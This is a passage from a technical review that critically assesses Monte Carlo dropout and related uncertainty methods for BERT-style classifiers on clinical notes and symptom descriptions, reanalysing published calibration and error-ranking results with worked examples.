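Fine-tuning can change confidence as much as MC dropout does. Vazhentsev and colleagues (2022) also trained ELECTRA with a penalty for giving higher confidence to predictions with a larger training error. The table shows their version of the area under the risk-coverage curve, which adds up the risks instead of averaging them; lower values are better.

| Training | Score | Paraphrase | Sentiment | Grammar |
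|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Softmax | 22.3 | 17.9 | 49.5 |
| Ordinary | Between-pass variance | 14.0 | 12.9 | 44.4 |
| With penalty | Softmax | 14.6 | 14.6 | 57.0 |
| With penalty | Between-pass variance | 12.8 | 12.2 | 46.8 |

For paraphrases, the penalty improved the softmax score about nine tenths as much as MC dropout did, with no extra forward passes. It made both scores worse for grammar.

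In one of the paper's headline results, overall accuracy would rise from 88.4% to 96.0% if experts correctly labelled the 20% of paraphrase cases that MC dropout rated most uncertain. That is 1.3 points more than with the softmax score, but only the MC dropout model had the penalty, which may explain some of the difference. The test set also has only about 400 sentence pairs, so 1.3 points is about five pairs.

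Part of the penalty's benefit may come from training for fewer *epochs*, or complete passes through the training data, because longer training tends to inflate the raw scores. The developers searched for the most accurate settings separately for each kind of training. The best settings for paraphrases used 12 epochs without the penalty and seven with it, and those for sentiment used 15 and five. For grammar, where the penalty did harm, they used eight and seven. An experiment that varied only the number of epochs would show whether shorter training contributed to the improvement.

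Inflated raw scores also affect the spread between passes. With the same shift of 0.4 as in the earlier yes/no example, the probability varies over a range of 0.08 for a patient with a raw score of 2 and 0.20 for one with a raw score of 0. If longer training doubles both the raw scores and the noise, the ranges become 0.03 and 0.38. The confident prediction now looks more stable, although the order of the two patients hasn't changed.

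*Focal loss* has the opposite effect on confidence. It multiplies the usual loss for a training text by $(1-p)^\gamma$, where $p$ is the probability the model gives to the labelled answer, so training concentrates on texts where $p$ is low. Suppose 80% of patients with a certain description have the disease. The usual loss is lowest when the model gives the disease a probability of 0.80, but focal loss with $\gamma = 2$ is lowest at about 0.63. If 95% have the disease, focal loss is lowest at about 0.75. These probabilities stay in the same order, so the ranking need not suffer. Focal loss may help a network that has become overconfident by memorising its training texts, but MC dropout lowers the averaged confidence further, and the two together can overcorrect.

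*Class weighting* makes errors on rare diseases count more in training, which can also change how cases rank by uncertainty. Suppose a description fits dengue 90% of the time and typhoid 10% of the time, and typhoid has nine times the weight. The output that minimizes the weighted loss is then 0.50 for each disease. An uncertainty score would rate the case as highly uncertain, although a prediction of dengue would be right 90% of the time. The weighting may still be sensible if missing typhoid is much more dangerous than missing dengue, but the output no longer estimates how often the diagnosis is correct.

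Keerthana and Hussain found that class weighting barely changed their results, with an ECE of 0.077 instead of 0.076. Their five groups were almost equal in size, so all the weights were close to one. The result is therefore weak evidence of how weighting would affect a dataset with 363 diagnoses, some of them rare.

### Using the uncertainty inside the network

UAT-LITE, the method that gives Hossain and colleagues' paper its name, uses the variation between passes to change the attention step. It needs no retraining and works as follows:

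1. In each pass, apply dropout to the vectors that represent the tokens before the first transformer layer.
2. For each token, calculate how much each number in its vector has varied over the passes so far, and average these standard deviations to get the token's uncertainty $u$.
3. In the next pass, multiply the token's attention scores by $e^{-\lambda u}$, where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the effect.
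4. After the last pass, average the raw scores for each answer and apply the softmax.

In the default version, $u$ belongs to the token collecting information from the others, and all of that token's attention scores shrink by the same factor. An uncertain token therefore spreads its attention more evenly over the text, although the paper describes the method as reducing the influence of unstable tokens.

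$u$ probably does not measure what the model has not learned. At a dropout rate of 0.1, a number's standard deviation over many masks is simply a third of its size. $u$ is also calculated before the network has used any context, so "cold" in the same position gets much the same uncertainty whether it means an infection or a low temperature. Hossain and colleagues tested whether the tokens kept their uncertainty ranking when they multiplied all the input vectors by a constant. The rank correlations were only 0.10 to 0.23, which suggests that the ranking is not very robust.

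On three general language tasks, UAT-LITE reduced BERT's average ECE from 0.107 to 0.096, a 10% reduction, although the abstract gives about 20%. Plain MC dropout with the same ten passes had a lower ECE than UAT-LITE on every task, averaging 0.089. UAT-LITE outperformed only the other two MC dropout baselines, although the paper states that it outperforms MC dropout.

The error rankings are less favourable to both methods. The paper reports AURC for six general language datasets, four of them chosen to differ from the training data. Plain MC dropout beat UAT-LITE on four of the six, but the ordinary softmax score also beat plain MC dropout on four, partly because dropout slightly reduced accuracy on some datasets. These tests used averaged confidence rather than between-pass variance or mutual information, which had the largest gains in the 2021 study. Still, they show that activating dropout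 throughout a BERT model does not guarantee a better ranking.

The two medical tests are even less conclusive. MedQA consists of medical exam questions and PubMedQA of questions about biomedical research.

| Dataset | Method | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | Ordinary run | 24.6% | 0.033 |
| MedQA | UAT-LITE | 24.9% | 0.040 |
| PubMedQA | Ordinary run | 62.0% | 0.114 |
| PubMedQA | UAT-LITE | 64.0% | 0.103 |

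Guessing would achieve 25% accuracy on questions with four options. Like Model X, a guessing model can have a low ECE, so we can learn almost nothing about finding diagnostic errors from the MedQA figures. Results on PubMedQA improved slightly, but each result comes from a single training run, and the paper gives no plain MC dropout figures for either dataset. In a separate test with ClinicalBERT, UAT-LITE reduced the ECE on MedQA by 25%, so even the direction of the effect depends on the model. Hossain and colleagues describe the medical tests as a stress test, not clinical validation. Ten passes of UAT-LITE took 22.7 times as long as an ordinary run.

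## Does it find errors in hospital and outpatient records?

Few researchers have tested MC dropout on clinical text. In *Uncertainty-aware deep learning in healthcare*, Loftus, Shickel and colleagues (2022) reviewed 30 studies of uncertainty in deep learning from three medical databases. MC dropout was the most common method, but none of the studies classified clinical notes. Twenty-four were about images, five predicted properties of chemical compounds, such as toxicity, and one predicted the course of Alzheimer's and Parkinson's disease from clinical, imaging, genetic and biochemical measurements. The studies reported their results too differently to combine in a meta-analysis.

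Their search required the words "deep learning" in the title or abstract, so it could have missed a paper that mentioned only BERT or transformers. A later survey, *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning in Healthcare*, found little more. Its table of healthcare studies has ten entries that use MC dropout, all on images, heart recordings, sensor data or tables of measurements. The only study of clinical text in the table instead classified cancer reports with a deep abstaining classifier, a network that learns during training to decline doubtful cases.

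Most of the evidence on real records comes from two studies. Vazhentsev and colleagues tested MC dropout on tasks involving diagnoses, billing codes, deaths and mental health. *CURA* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) used it as a baseline for its own method, which predicts deaths and lengths of stay from discharge summaries.

### Three large datasets, three different results

Vazhentsev and colleagues used 20 passes with every dropout layer active. They trained five models from different random starts for most datasets, but only one for the nine million outpatient visits. The table shows their normalised areas over the part of the curve where the model refers at most half of cases. As before, 1 is perfect referral and 0 is random.

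| Task | Softmax score | MC dropout |
|---|---|---|
| Death (MIMIC-III) | 0.38 | 0.48 to 0.49 |
| One of 363 diagnoses (outpatient visits) | 0.40 | Averaged confidence 0.44, mutual information 0.33, between-pass variance 0.28 |
| Any of 50 codes (MIMIC-IV) | 0.25 | Below 0 for all three scores |

MC dropout helped find errors in predictions of patient death. For outpatient diagnoses, it helped or hurt depending on the formula used to calculate uncertainty. For billing codes, it did worse than referring notes for review at random.

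Suppose a model is wrong about 10% of patients, and its error rate is averaged over all referral rates from 0 to 50%. Random referral would leave the average at 10%, and perfect referral would lower it to 1.0%. The softmax score's normalised area of 0.38 corresponds to an average of 6.6%, and MC dropout's 0.48 corresponds to 5.7%. MC dropout would therefore remove about one in seven of the errors that remain with the softmax score, but would need 20 times the computation.

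### Predicting deaths

The softmax result for deaths conflicts with the −0.27 for entropy from the same run, so it needs checking before anyone compares MC dropout with it. The −0.27 looks like a good ranking scored in reverse order. If uncertainty follows normal distributions with the same spread for right and wrong predictions, and 10% of predictions are wrong, reversing a ranking with a normalised area of 0.38 gives about −0.28. If the entropy ranking was reversed, the softmax result is sound, and so is MC dropout's lead over it. This is only a guess, and it doesn't explain why the two scores agree on the depression and anxiety datasets.

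The three MC dropout scores came out almost the same, which is less surprising. If dropout noise in the raw score were equally strong for every patient, all three would rank the patients in the same order as the ordinary softmax score, as in the earlier yes/no example.

MC dropout's lead over softmax must therefore have another source. The noise may have been stronger for patients the model misclassified, as the method's supporters would hope. Alternatively, averaging the passes may have changed some predictions, so that the scores ranked different sets of errors. Vazhentsev and colleagues do not state which run supplied their predictions, so their results cannot distinguish between these explanations.

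Wang and colleagues found no such gain. They used discharge summaries from MIMIC-IV, with about 323,000 hospital stays for predicting death within 7 or 30 days of discharge and about 142,000 for three other tasks. They excluded summaries written during or after a death in hospital, because a manual check of a few showed that these mostly described the death itself. They fine-tuned three models:

- BioGPT, a generative model pretrained on biomedical text, which they turned into a classifier by adding a classification layer;
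- BioClinicalBERT, their name for the hospital-note model of Alsentzer and colleagues;
- ClinicalBERT, a separate model from another group that shares the name.

After fine-tuning, they froze the model and trained 32 small networks, called heads, to predict the outcome from its summary vectors. An ordinary prediction is the average over the 32 heads. For MC dropout, they kept dropout active in the heads at a rate of 0.5 and averaged ten passes. The table shows the area under the risk-coverage curve (lower is better), with the ordinary result before the slash and the MC dropout result after it. The percentages are the shares of patients with the outcome.

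| Outcome | BioGPT | BioClinicalBERT | ClinicalBERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death within 7 days (0.88%) | 0.008 / 0.009 | 0.030 / 0.025 | 0.018 / 0.019 |
| Death within 30 days (2.87%) | 0.024 / 0.024 | 0.033 / 0.033 | 0.034 / 0.035 |
| Death in hospital (1.71%) | 0.015 / 0.015 | 0.076 / 0.077 | 0.097 / 0.098 |
| Over one day in intensive care (2.50%) | 0.064 / 0.066 | 0.128 / 0.129 | 0.157 / 0.162 |
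| Discharge within 12 hours (0.74%) | 0.007 / 0.007 | 0.095 / 0.112 | 0.082 / 0.085 |

MC dropout was worse in ten of the 15 comparisons, equal in four and better in one. Each difference is smaller than the variation between the five rounds of cross-validation, which suggests that MC dropout changed almost nothing.

The experiment's design makes this outcome likely. Dropout was active only in the heads, so every pass over a note used the same summary vector. Shelmanov and colleagues had already found that averaged confidence did no better than softmax when only the last dropout layer was active. If each of the 32 heads has its own mask, a single pass already averages over 32 masks, which leaves little room for the passes to differ. The study also doesn't test variance or mutual information. Its only uncertainty score is the entropy of the averaged probability, which ranks two-outcome cases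 in the same order as averaged confidence.

The two studies' results are compatible if dropout helps only when it is applied to the body of the transformer. But the studies also differ in their patients, dropout rates, numbers of passes and baselines, and nobody has run both versions of dropout on the same clinical notes.

### When most errors are false alarms

The areas in the table also show a problem with counting errors for rare outcomes. A program that predicted survival for every patient would be wrong for 1.71% of hospital stays, and with random referral its area would be 0.017. ClinicalBERT with MC dropout has an area of 0.098, nearly six times as large. Both BERT models do worse than this kind of program on all five tasks, with or without dropout.

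The program would be useless to a hospital because it would miss every death. It does well on this measure because the measure weights false alarms and missed deaths equally, and ClinicalBERT raises many false alarms. With MC dropout, ClinicalBERT's Brier score for deaths in hospital is 0.170. Only 1.71% of the patients died, so those patients can account for at most a fifth of that score under either common version of the formula. The rest comes from survivors whose predicted risk was too high.

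The likely cause is that Wang and colleagues used class weighting in training, which inflates the predicted risks of rare outcomes and has a large effect on their calibration results. Predicting the average seven-day risk of 0.88% for every patient would give a negative log-likelihood of 0.050 (lower is better), while BioGPT gets 0.120 from an ordinary run and 0.127 with MC dropout. The average risk also scores better than both approaches on all five tasks with all three models, and even the study's own method does worse than the average risk on this measure. MC dropout was therefore applied to probabilities that training had deliberately distorted, and averaging passes cannot undo that.

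Wang and colleagues also conclude that the ordinary run and MC dropout are severely overconfident, because most patients in the seven-day task have an uncertainty close to zero. They measure uncertainty as entropy, on a scale where a 50% risk gets 1. But only 0.88% of patients die within a week of going home, so a perfectly calibrated model would have an average uncertainty of at most 0.07. Near-zero uncertainty may therefore be justified for most patients.

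The study's *false reassurance rate* is closer to what worries clinicians. It is the share of patients with the outcome whom the model rated as both low risk and low uncertainty, using a cut-off of 0.1 for each. MC dropout had a slightly lower rate than the other methods for deaths in hospital, and the study's own method had the lowest rate for the other four outcomes.

With two outcomes, an uncertainty below 0.1 means a predicted risk below about 1.3% or above 98.7%. The measure counts patients with the outcome whose predicted risk was below 1.3%, so a method can improve its rate by raising every patient's predicted risk, without getting better at identifying which ones will die. For rare outcomes, most patients with uncertain predictions are those with a raised predicted risk, so a hospital that referred them would select much the same patients as one that sorted by predicted risk alone.

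### One diagnosis out of 363

In the outpatient data, averaged confidence was better than the softmax score by 0.04, while between-pass variance was worse by 0.12. All three MC dropout scores use the same 20 passes over the same visits, so the differences between them must come from their formulas.

Variance can be a poor indicator of error when the probability is spread over many diagnoses. Suppose a visit record mentions only a cough and a mild fever, and ten respiratory codes fit it equally well, so each gets a probability of about 0.10. Dropout noise in a raw score changes a probability roughly in proportion to that probability, so each of the ten changes very little and the variance is low, even though the prediction is wrong nine times out of ten.

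A small calculation shows how far this can distort a ranking. Let dropout add independent noise with a standard deviation of $s$ to the raw score of every diagnosis. For small $s$, the variance summed over all diagnoses and the mutual information are approximately

$$V \approx s^2\left[\sum_k p_k^2-2\sum_k p_k^3+\Big(\sum_k p_k^2\Big)^2\right], \qquad I \approx \frac{s^2}{2}\left(1-\sum_k p_k^2\right)$$

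The table gives both scores for $s=1$, which changes the size of the numbers but not the order of the cases. It assumes that the probabilities are well calibrated.

| Probabilities | Chance of a correct prediction | Variance | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 and 0.05 | 95% | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| 0.80 and 0.20 | 80% | 0.10 | 0.16 |
| 0.50 and 0.50 | 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Ten diagnoses at 0.10 | 10% | 0.09 | 0.45 |
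| Twenty diagnoses at 0.05 | 5% | 0.05 | 0.48 |

Ranking by variance makes the cough with ten possible codes look slightly safer than a visit where the model gives its top code 80% probability. Averaged confidence ranks them correctly, with an uncertainty of 0.90 for the cough and 0.20 for the other visit. The problem with variance may be worse in practice because similar diagnoses tend to have similar weights in the classification layer. Dropout before that layer therefore shifts their raw scores together, and a shared shift doesn't change how the probability is split between them.

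This also explains why variance did as well as the other scores for predictions of death. With two outcomes, the probability is most evenly spread at 50/50, which is also where the variance peaks. Variance did well in the general-language tests by Shelmanov and colleagues too, but those tests also had only two classes, so they are a poor guide to a classifier with hundreds of diagnoses.

Mutual information puts all five rows in the right order, and in the outpatient data it scored 0.33, above variance (0.28) but below the softmax score (0.40). If dropout noise were equally strong for every visit, mutual information should have come close to softmax. The noise seems to have varied between visits in a way that had little to do with errors, which made the ranking worse. If MC dropout measured what the model had not learned, this variation should have improved the ranking.

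Perhaps few of the errors came from insufficient training. Nine million visits provide plenty of examples of common diagnoses, and many of the remaining mistakes probably concern records that fit several codes. More training would not resolve those mistakes, and mutual information and variance are not designed to detect them. Averaged confidence responds to uncertainty from both insufficient training and ambiguous records, so it is the safer choice for a clinic that wants to catch errors of any origin.

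Averaged confidence has only a small lead over softmax. If the classifier were wrong about 40% of visits, the average error rate over the same referral rates would be 30.6% with averaged confidence and 31.5% with softmax. There were so many visits that chance differences between patients hardly matter, but Vazhentsev and colleagues trained only one outpatient model. With a second model, the lead might be 0.08 or zero. The gap of 0.12 between softmax and variance is less likely to disappear, because there is a mathematical reason to expect it.

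### Fifty codes in one note

The failure on billing codes is the most striking result in the comparison, but probably the least informative about MC dropout. At the usual dropout rate, confidence averaged over repeated passes should rank notes much as an ordinary run does, provided that the same rule combines the 50 codes into one score. In the outpatient data, the two differed by only 0.04. The repeated passes are therefore unlikely to explain a fall from 0.25 to below zero. A difference in how the study combined the codes seems more likely, but Vazhentsev and colleagues do not describe that step for MC dropout.

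Some rules would produce this kind of failure, such as one that refers notes by an uncertainty score equal to one minus the highest probability of any code. Suppose the model gives one patient a single code at 0.80 and the other 49 codes at 0.01 each, and gives a sicker patient one code at 0.99, six at 0.70 and 43 at 0.02. If these probabilities are calibrated and the model assigns every code above one half, it will make an average of 0.69 errors for the first patient and 2.67 for the sicker one. But the first patient's note scores 0.20 and the sicker patient's scores 0.01, so the rule refers the note with fewer expected errors. Since very sick patients often have at least one obvious diagnosis as well as several doubtful ones, a hospital that used this rule could easily do worse than chance.

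Adding up the uncertainty of all 50 codes would put these two notes in the right order, but it can fail when the study measures quality by each note's F1. Suppose ten codes apply to a note, and the model finds eight of them and adds two wrong ones. It has made four wrong decisions, and the note's F1 is 0.80. In another note, only one code applies and the model misses it, so a single wrong decision gives an F1 of zero. A summed score will tend to refer the note with ten codes instead of the other note, which has the worse F1.

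Referring individual codes avoids both problems, and the two patients above show why it raised accuracy so much more than referring whole notes. In 100 notes, half like the first patient's and half like the sicker one's, the expected number of wrong decisions is 168. Referring ten whole notes from the sicker group removes about 27 errors, or 16%. Referring the 500 least certain decisions, also 10% of all decisions, removes about 103, or 61%. Doubtful codes are scattered over many notes, so a person who reviews a whole note mostly confirms decisions the model had right.

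These figures overstate the saving in labour. In the example, all 100 notes contain at least one referred code, so a human coder would have to open them all. A coder who has to read most of a long note to settle one code may not save much time by skipping the other 49. Because Vazhentsev and colleagues used an ordinary run for this comparison, it is still unknown whether MC dropout would choose which codes to refer better than a sigmoid probability.

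### Depression and anxiety

The five mental health datasets contain between 190 and 557 texts, and their results vary too much between training runs to show whether MC dropout works. On the 202-person anxiety dataset, the normalised area for mutual information has a standard deviation of 0.37, so two models that differ only in their random starting point would typically have areas about 0.4 apart. That gap is large enough that the score could look excellent in one run and harmful in the next.

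Averaging five models helps only a little. The 95% confidence interval for their average of 0.02 runs from about −0.44 to 0.48, which includes clearly harmful rankings at the low end and matches the result for deaths in MIMIC-III at the high end. The interval covers only the variation between models, and using another sample of patients would add more variation.

The number of errors limits what such a dataset can show. If researchers hold back a fifth of 190 texts for testing and the model classifies three quarters of them correctly, the test set contains about ten errors. If the score's true AUROC for detecting errors is 0.70, the measured value would usually fall between 0.50 and 0.90. With 557 texts and the same accuracy, there would be about 28 errors and a range of 0.58 to 0.82. A test of that size could show that a score is better than chance, but could hardly show that one score is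 better than another.

In the general-language tests, all-layer MC dropout raised ELECTRA's AUROC by three to eight points. A study would need about 400 held-out texts for even a 50% chance of detecting a four-point gain, assuming the estimated AUROCs of the two scores being compared have a correlation of 0.8. With a fifth of the data held out, the study would need about 2,000 labelled patients, several times as many as in the largest of the five datasets.

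Five datasets are also too few to establish an effect, even if the results all point the same way. If MC dropout had no effect, it would still come out ahead on all five about 3% of the time and behind on all five just as often. Being ahead on all five would therefore fall just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance in a two-sided test. Cross-validation would make better use of these small samples because it would test each text once. With the same accuracy, a dataset of 190 texts would then provide about 48 errors instead of ten.

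## Does it find errors in symptom descriptions?

Classifiers make few mistakes on Symptom2Disease, the best-known set of symptom descriptions, so an uncertainty score has little to detect. CLIN-LLM, which Hasan and colleagues trained on this dataset, gave the labelled diagnosis for about 98% of 240 held-out texts and flagged about 18% of cases for expert review. Hasan and colleagues present the flags as a safeguard against misdiagnosis, but they do not report how many of the misdiagnosed texts were flagged.

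### What 43 flags could have caught

CLIN-LLM runs BioBERT once on each text and repeats only the classification head with dropout on. It averages the passes to choose a diagnosis and uses the variance between passes as its uncertainty score. If the variance exceeds a threshold, the system sends the case to an expert. Otherwise it retrieves similar doctor–patient conversations, and a generative model uses them to write a treatment recommendation. The paper doesn't report the dropout rate, the number of passes or how the variances for 24 diseases are combined into one score.

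Flagging 18% of 240 texts means about 43 flags. In a preprint from October 2025, Hasan and colleagues list the results for each disease, which show exactly five errors: one text each for asthma, chicken pox, dengue, impetigo and migraine. (Both versions of the paper state that 21 of the 24 diseases had no errors, but this table shows 19.)

If the flags covered all five errors, the other 38 flags, or 88%, would still fall on correct predictions. Flagging 43 texts at random would catch 0.9 errors on average. These are the possible outcomes:

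| Errors caught | Flags on correct predictions | Error rate among the 197 unflagged texts | Chance of catching at least this many at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 2.5% | 100% |
| 1 | 98% | 2.0% | 63% |
| 2 | 95% | 1.5% | 22% |
| 3 | 93% | 1.0% | 4% |
| 4 | 91% | 0.5% | 0.4% |
| 5 | 88% | 0% | 0.02% |

Catching three or more of the five errors would be reasonable evidence that the flags beat chance, while catching one or two could easily be luck. Even catching all five would leave the quality of the ranking unclear, because the AUROC for error detection could be anywhere from 0.84 (if the errors had the lowest variances in the flagged group) to 1 (if they had the highest).

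Work by Shelmanov and colleagues gives some reason to expect a weaker result. They found that when only the last dropout layer was active, variance between passes ranked errors less well than the softmax score did. But they tested two-class tasks in general English, so their finding may not carry over to classifying 24 diseases.

In the best case, an expert would find one error in every nine flagged texts, compared with one in 48 when checking texts at random. A clinic might accept that many false alarms for a dangerous disease. But readers can't tell from the paper whether the real rate is closer to one in nine or one in 48.

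The 18% flag rate is also less informative than it seems, because Hasan and colleagues measured it on the same validation texts they used to set the threshold. A developer can get almost any flag rate on those texts by moving the threshold. With the same threshold, the rate on another 240 texts of the same kind could fall anywhere between about 11% and 25% by chance alone. Descriptions from real patients could change it much more.

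### A curve that should have risen

Hasan and colleagues come closest to testing the confidence score when they plot precision against a confidence threshold. Precision is the share of the model's predictions of a disease that are right. It stays at about 98% at every threshold, and they conclude from this that the model is well calibrated.

A useful confidence score would produce a different curve. Suppose the model gives 200 texts a confidence of 0.995 and the other 40 a confidence of 0.90, and both are accurate. It would make about one error in the first group and four in the second, so precision over all 240 texts would be 97.9%. Raising the threshold to 0.95 would remove the second group and increase precision to 99.5%.

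If precision stays flat instead, the threshold either removes right and wrong predictions in the same proportion, as random removal would, or removes none at all. In both cases, the remaining predictions are no safer than before.

A flat curve also suggests poor calibration. If predictions with a confidence of 0.60 are right 98% of the time, the model is underconfident by 38 percentage points. The curve would be consistent with good calibration only if nearly all the confidences were close to 0.98, as with Model X above.

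The paper's second graph shows that recall, the share of patients with a disease whom the model identifies, also stays at about 98% at every threshold. Recall normally counts a withheld prediction as a miss, so withholding 18% of the texts would limit it to about 82%. Since recall stayed at about 98%, no threshold can have withheld any correct predictions, and since precision did not change either, none can have withheld errors.

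Perhaps every prediction had a confidence above the highest threshold. The passes could then hardly have disagreed, and the system would have picked its 43 flags from tiny differences in variance. Or the graphs may not show thresholds at all. According to their captions, the curves run "over 10 epochs", which is how long the model trained.

The paper also reports an AUROC of 1.00 for 16 diseases and 0.86 for dengue, but these figures are for diagnosing each disease, not for detecting errors. It reports no ECE, Brier score or AUROC for error detection, so it lacks most of the evidence needed to show that its uncertainty score tracks errors.

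### Two patients who received treatment advice

Two of the six example cases in Hasan and colleagues' paper suggest what kinds of errors the uncertainty check can miss. In one, a patient reports trouble breathing and chest pressure. CLIN-LLM diagnoses pneumonia and recommends antibiotics, rest, fluids, an oxygen check and possibly a chest X-ray. The same symptoms can mean a heart attack, but the model could not have suggested that because heart attack is not one of the 24 diseases in Symptom2Disease.

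The other patient has aching joints, tiredness and rashes. The system diagnoses dengue, although the patient does not mention a fever. Psoriasis with joint inflammation would also fit, as would lupus, which is not on the list.

The paper does not give the uncertainty scores for these cases, but its published procedure has the system write a treatment recommendation only if the variance is below the threshold. Both patients received a recommendation, so both cases seem to have passed the check. The clinicians who reviewed the outputs rated the first "Approved" and the second "Excellent", but they were judging the diagnosis and treatment together from a sentence or two, and nobody had examined the patients.

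Two examples can't show how often this happens. But an uncertainty check should be most useful for short, vague descriptions like these, and a clinic would want to know why neither triggered it.

### A dataset that word counts can solve

The larger problem is that even simple classifiers can label Symptom2Disease almost perfectly. Ahmed (2026), in *Is a 9B Decision Foundation Model Needed for Symptom-to-Disease Classification?*, trained several on 960 of its texts and tested them on the other 240. The classifiers count the words and two-word phrases in each text, give more weight to those that appear in few texts, and add up the evidence for each disease. They are not pretrained and use no word order beyond those pairs. Two of them reached 98.75% accuracy and took less than a millisecond per text on a laptop.

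The same study fine-tuned Clef-Flash, a model with nine billion parameters that scores a fixed list of answers in a single run. It reached 95.42%, but Ahmed chose the best of its five training epochs by accuracy on the test texts, which tends to inflate the result. In *Optimizing classification of diseases through language model analysis of symptoms*, Hassan, Abd El-Hafeez and Shams (2024) trained a BERT-based classifier with two optimisers, the algorithms that adjust the weights, and also tried a BiLSTM, an older type of network.

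| Classifier | Accuracy | Errors in 240 texts |
|---|---|---|
| BERT variant, first optimiser | 99.58% | 1 |
| Word counts | 98.75% | 3 |
| BERT variant, second optimiser | 98.33% | 4 |
| CLIN-LLM (BioBERT) | 98% | 5 |
| BiLSTM | 97.08% | 7 |
| Clef-Flash | 95.42% | 11 |

The error counts for the BERT variant and the BiLSTM assume that the 2024 study also held out 240 texts, which fits its accuracies exactly. The studies may have used different splits, and the first five rows differ by only six errors, so their order means little. Still, the table undermines Hasan and colleagues' claim that CLIN-LLM's lead over ClinicalBERT comes partly from MC dropout, because a word-count classifier does just as well without any uncertainty method. Their comparison with earlier work also lists Naive Bayes, another simple word-based method, at 99.0% on the same dataset.

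Ahmed's explanation is that the texts are short and use distinctive words. They range from 12 to 55 words and average 31. Their origin is poorly documented, and Ahmed does not assume that real patients wrote them. If someone wrote 50 descriptions of each disease from a list of its typical symptoms, the same telltale phrases would recur.

Near-duplicates could make the dataset even easier. *An Advanced NLP Framework for Automated Medical Diagnosis with DeBERTa* describes the 50 texts for each disease as unique, but unique texts can differ by only a word or two. A random split would put about four fifths of any held-out text's near-copies in the training set. The model could then classify that text correctly from memorized examples, and its uncertainty on the text would be a poor guide to how it handles a new patient.

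Text preprocessing for CLIN-LLM may have increased this risk. Hasan and colleagues reduced words to their basic forms and replaced medical synonyms with a common term, so "dyspnea" and "shortness of breath" became the same term. Descriptions that differed only in such wording would have become identical. A simple check would be to find the most similar training text for each held-out text, then see whether accuracy falls when the closest matches are left out.

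In one experiment, Ahmed wrote a description of psoriasis for Clef-Flash and deleted one clause at a time. With the full text, the model gave psoriasis a probability above 99.99%. Without the clause about dry, silvery scales, that probability fell to 0.12%, and the model predicted impetigo with a probability of 99.59%. Deleting any other clause changed the probability of psoriasis by less than 0.001 percentage points.

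A patient who forgot to mention the scales would therefore get a wrong diagnosis with almost complete confidence. This example is a single invented text. Clef-Flash also does not use MC dropout, so stochastic passes might have shown some uncertainty. Researchers could test this by deleting the most important clause from every held-out text in the same way, which would produce many more errors, and checking whether the passes start to disagree.

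Without something like this, Symptom2Disease is too small and too easy to test error detection properly. With five errors among 240 texts, a measured AUROC of 0.80 would have a 95% confidence interval from about 0.56 to 1. At 98% accuracy, collecting 50 errors would take about 2,400 held-out texts, twice the size of the whole dataset.

Hasan and colleagues could have evaluated the flag on more errors. They mention five-fold cross-validation, which tests every text once and would have produced about 25 errors, narrowing the interval to between 0.69 and 0.91. They also tested CLIN-LLM on three other datasets, where it was wrong more often. On a set of real doctor–patient conversations, its accuracy was 92.1%, or about one error in 13 predictions. The flag rate and number of errors caught on that dataset would be far more informative than the 18%, but the paper gives only accuracy, precision,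 recall and F1 for it.

### Harder medical texts

Classifiers make plenty of errors on other medical text tasks, although those tasks are further from diagnosis. In *Domain-specific or Uncertainty-aware models*, Sinha, Mickus and colleagues (2024) compared ordinary and Bayesian classifiers on three English and three French datasets. They used a general and a medical version of BERT for each language. For MC dropout, they applied dropout at the classification layer and averaged three passes. The table shows the ECE of the ordinary classifier before the slash and of MC dropout after it.

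| Task | General model | Medical model |
|---|---|---|
| Disease group of a medical abstract | 0.139 / 0.150 | 0.145 / 0.124 |
| Whether one clinical statement follows from another | 0.128 / 0.121 | 0.158 / 0.157 |
| Smoking status from a discharge record | 0.296 / 0.277 | 0.226 / 0.206 |
| Purpose of a spoken prescription (French) | 0.456 / 0.485 | 0.393 / 0.507 |
| Number of correct answers to an exam question (French) | 0.326 / 0.382 | 0.303 / 0.312 |
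| Specialty of a scientific abstract (French) | 0.232 / 0.152 | 0.210 / 0.069 |

MC dropout had lower ECE in seven of the 12 comparisons and higher ECE in five. The Brier scores also split seven to five. One would expect roughly this split if the method made no consistent difference.

Even the large improvements may not come mainly from the repeated dropout passes. Sinha and colleagues trained the MC dropout models separately from the standard ones and chose each model's learning rate and number of epochs by its F1 on validation data. In all 12 pairs, the models with and without MC dropout had different settings. On the French abstracts, for example, the general model trained for 15 epochs without MC dropout and 10 with it. Longer training tends to inflate confidence, so the shorter training could explain part of the drop from 0.232 to 0.152. Running the same trained model with dropout on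 and off would have avoided this problem.

A model can have a high ECE because it is underconfident. On the prescription task, the medical model with MC dropout was right 89% of the time, but its ECE of 0.507 suggests an average confidence of only about 0.38. A program that always chose the most common category would probably be more accurate, since that category makes up 92% of the training data.

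Sinha and colleagues also tested error ranking, but only for DropConnect, a related method that sets random weights to zero instead of random values in a layer's output. DropConnect had the best average F1 on the validation data. They ranked predictions by entropy and reported what amounts to the AUROC for error detection, as a percentage. The medical models improved on four of six tasks, by 2.5 to 4.4 points, and got slightly worse on the other two. The general models improved on two tasks and got worse on four, by at most 1.6 points in either direction.

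Each model's AUROC was measured on its own errors, so a higher AUROC could mean that those errors were easier to find. The reported entropies are also inconsistent with the other results. For the French abstracts, the ordinary medical model's average entropy is 2.45, close to the maximum of 2.48 for 12 equally likely specialties. At that entropy, the average probability of the model's top prediction could be at most about 0.17. With an accuracy of 62%, its ECE would then be at least 0.45, but the paper reports 0.21. The software may have applied the softmax twice before calculating entropy, which would make the probabilities more equal but probably change the ranking of the predictions only a little.

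Sinha and colleagues conclude that the task matters much more than the type of classifier. The error rankings support this, with AUROCs of 62 to 67 on the English abstracts and 72 to 76 on the discharge records across all models and methods. All the differences in entropy between right and wrong predictions were highly significant, even where the AUROC was 62, which would be a weak basis for deciding which cases to check.

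### Changing the dropout itself

Azam, Razzak and colleagues (2024), in *From Uncertainty to Trust*, tried to improve MC dropout for small medical datasets. Their method, kernel dropout, passes the text's features through a mathematical function before the dropout layers, and a function that squares its input worked best. They also treat the dropout rate as uncertain and give it a prior distribution. They chose the prior because it gave the best F1, but it is a strange assumption to start from. It puts nearly all its probability on rates extremely close to 0 or 1, so before any data come in, a layer keeps either almost everything or almost nothing.

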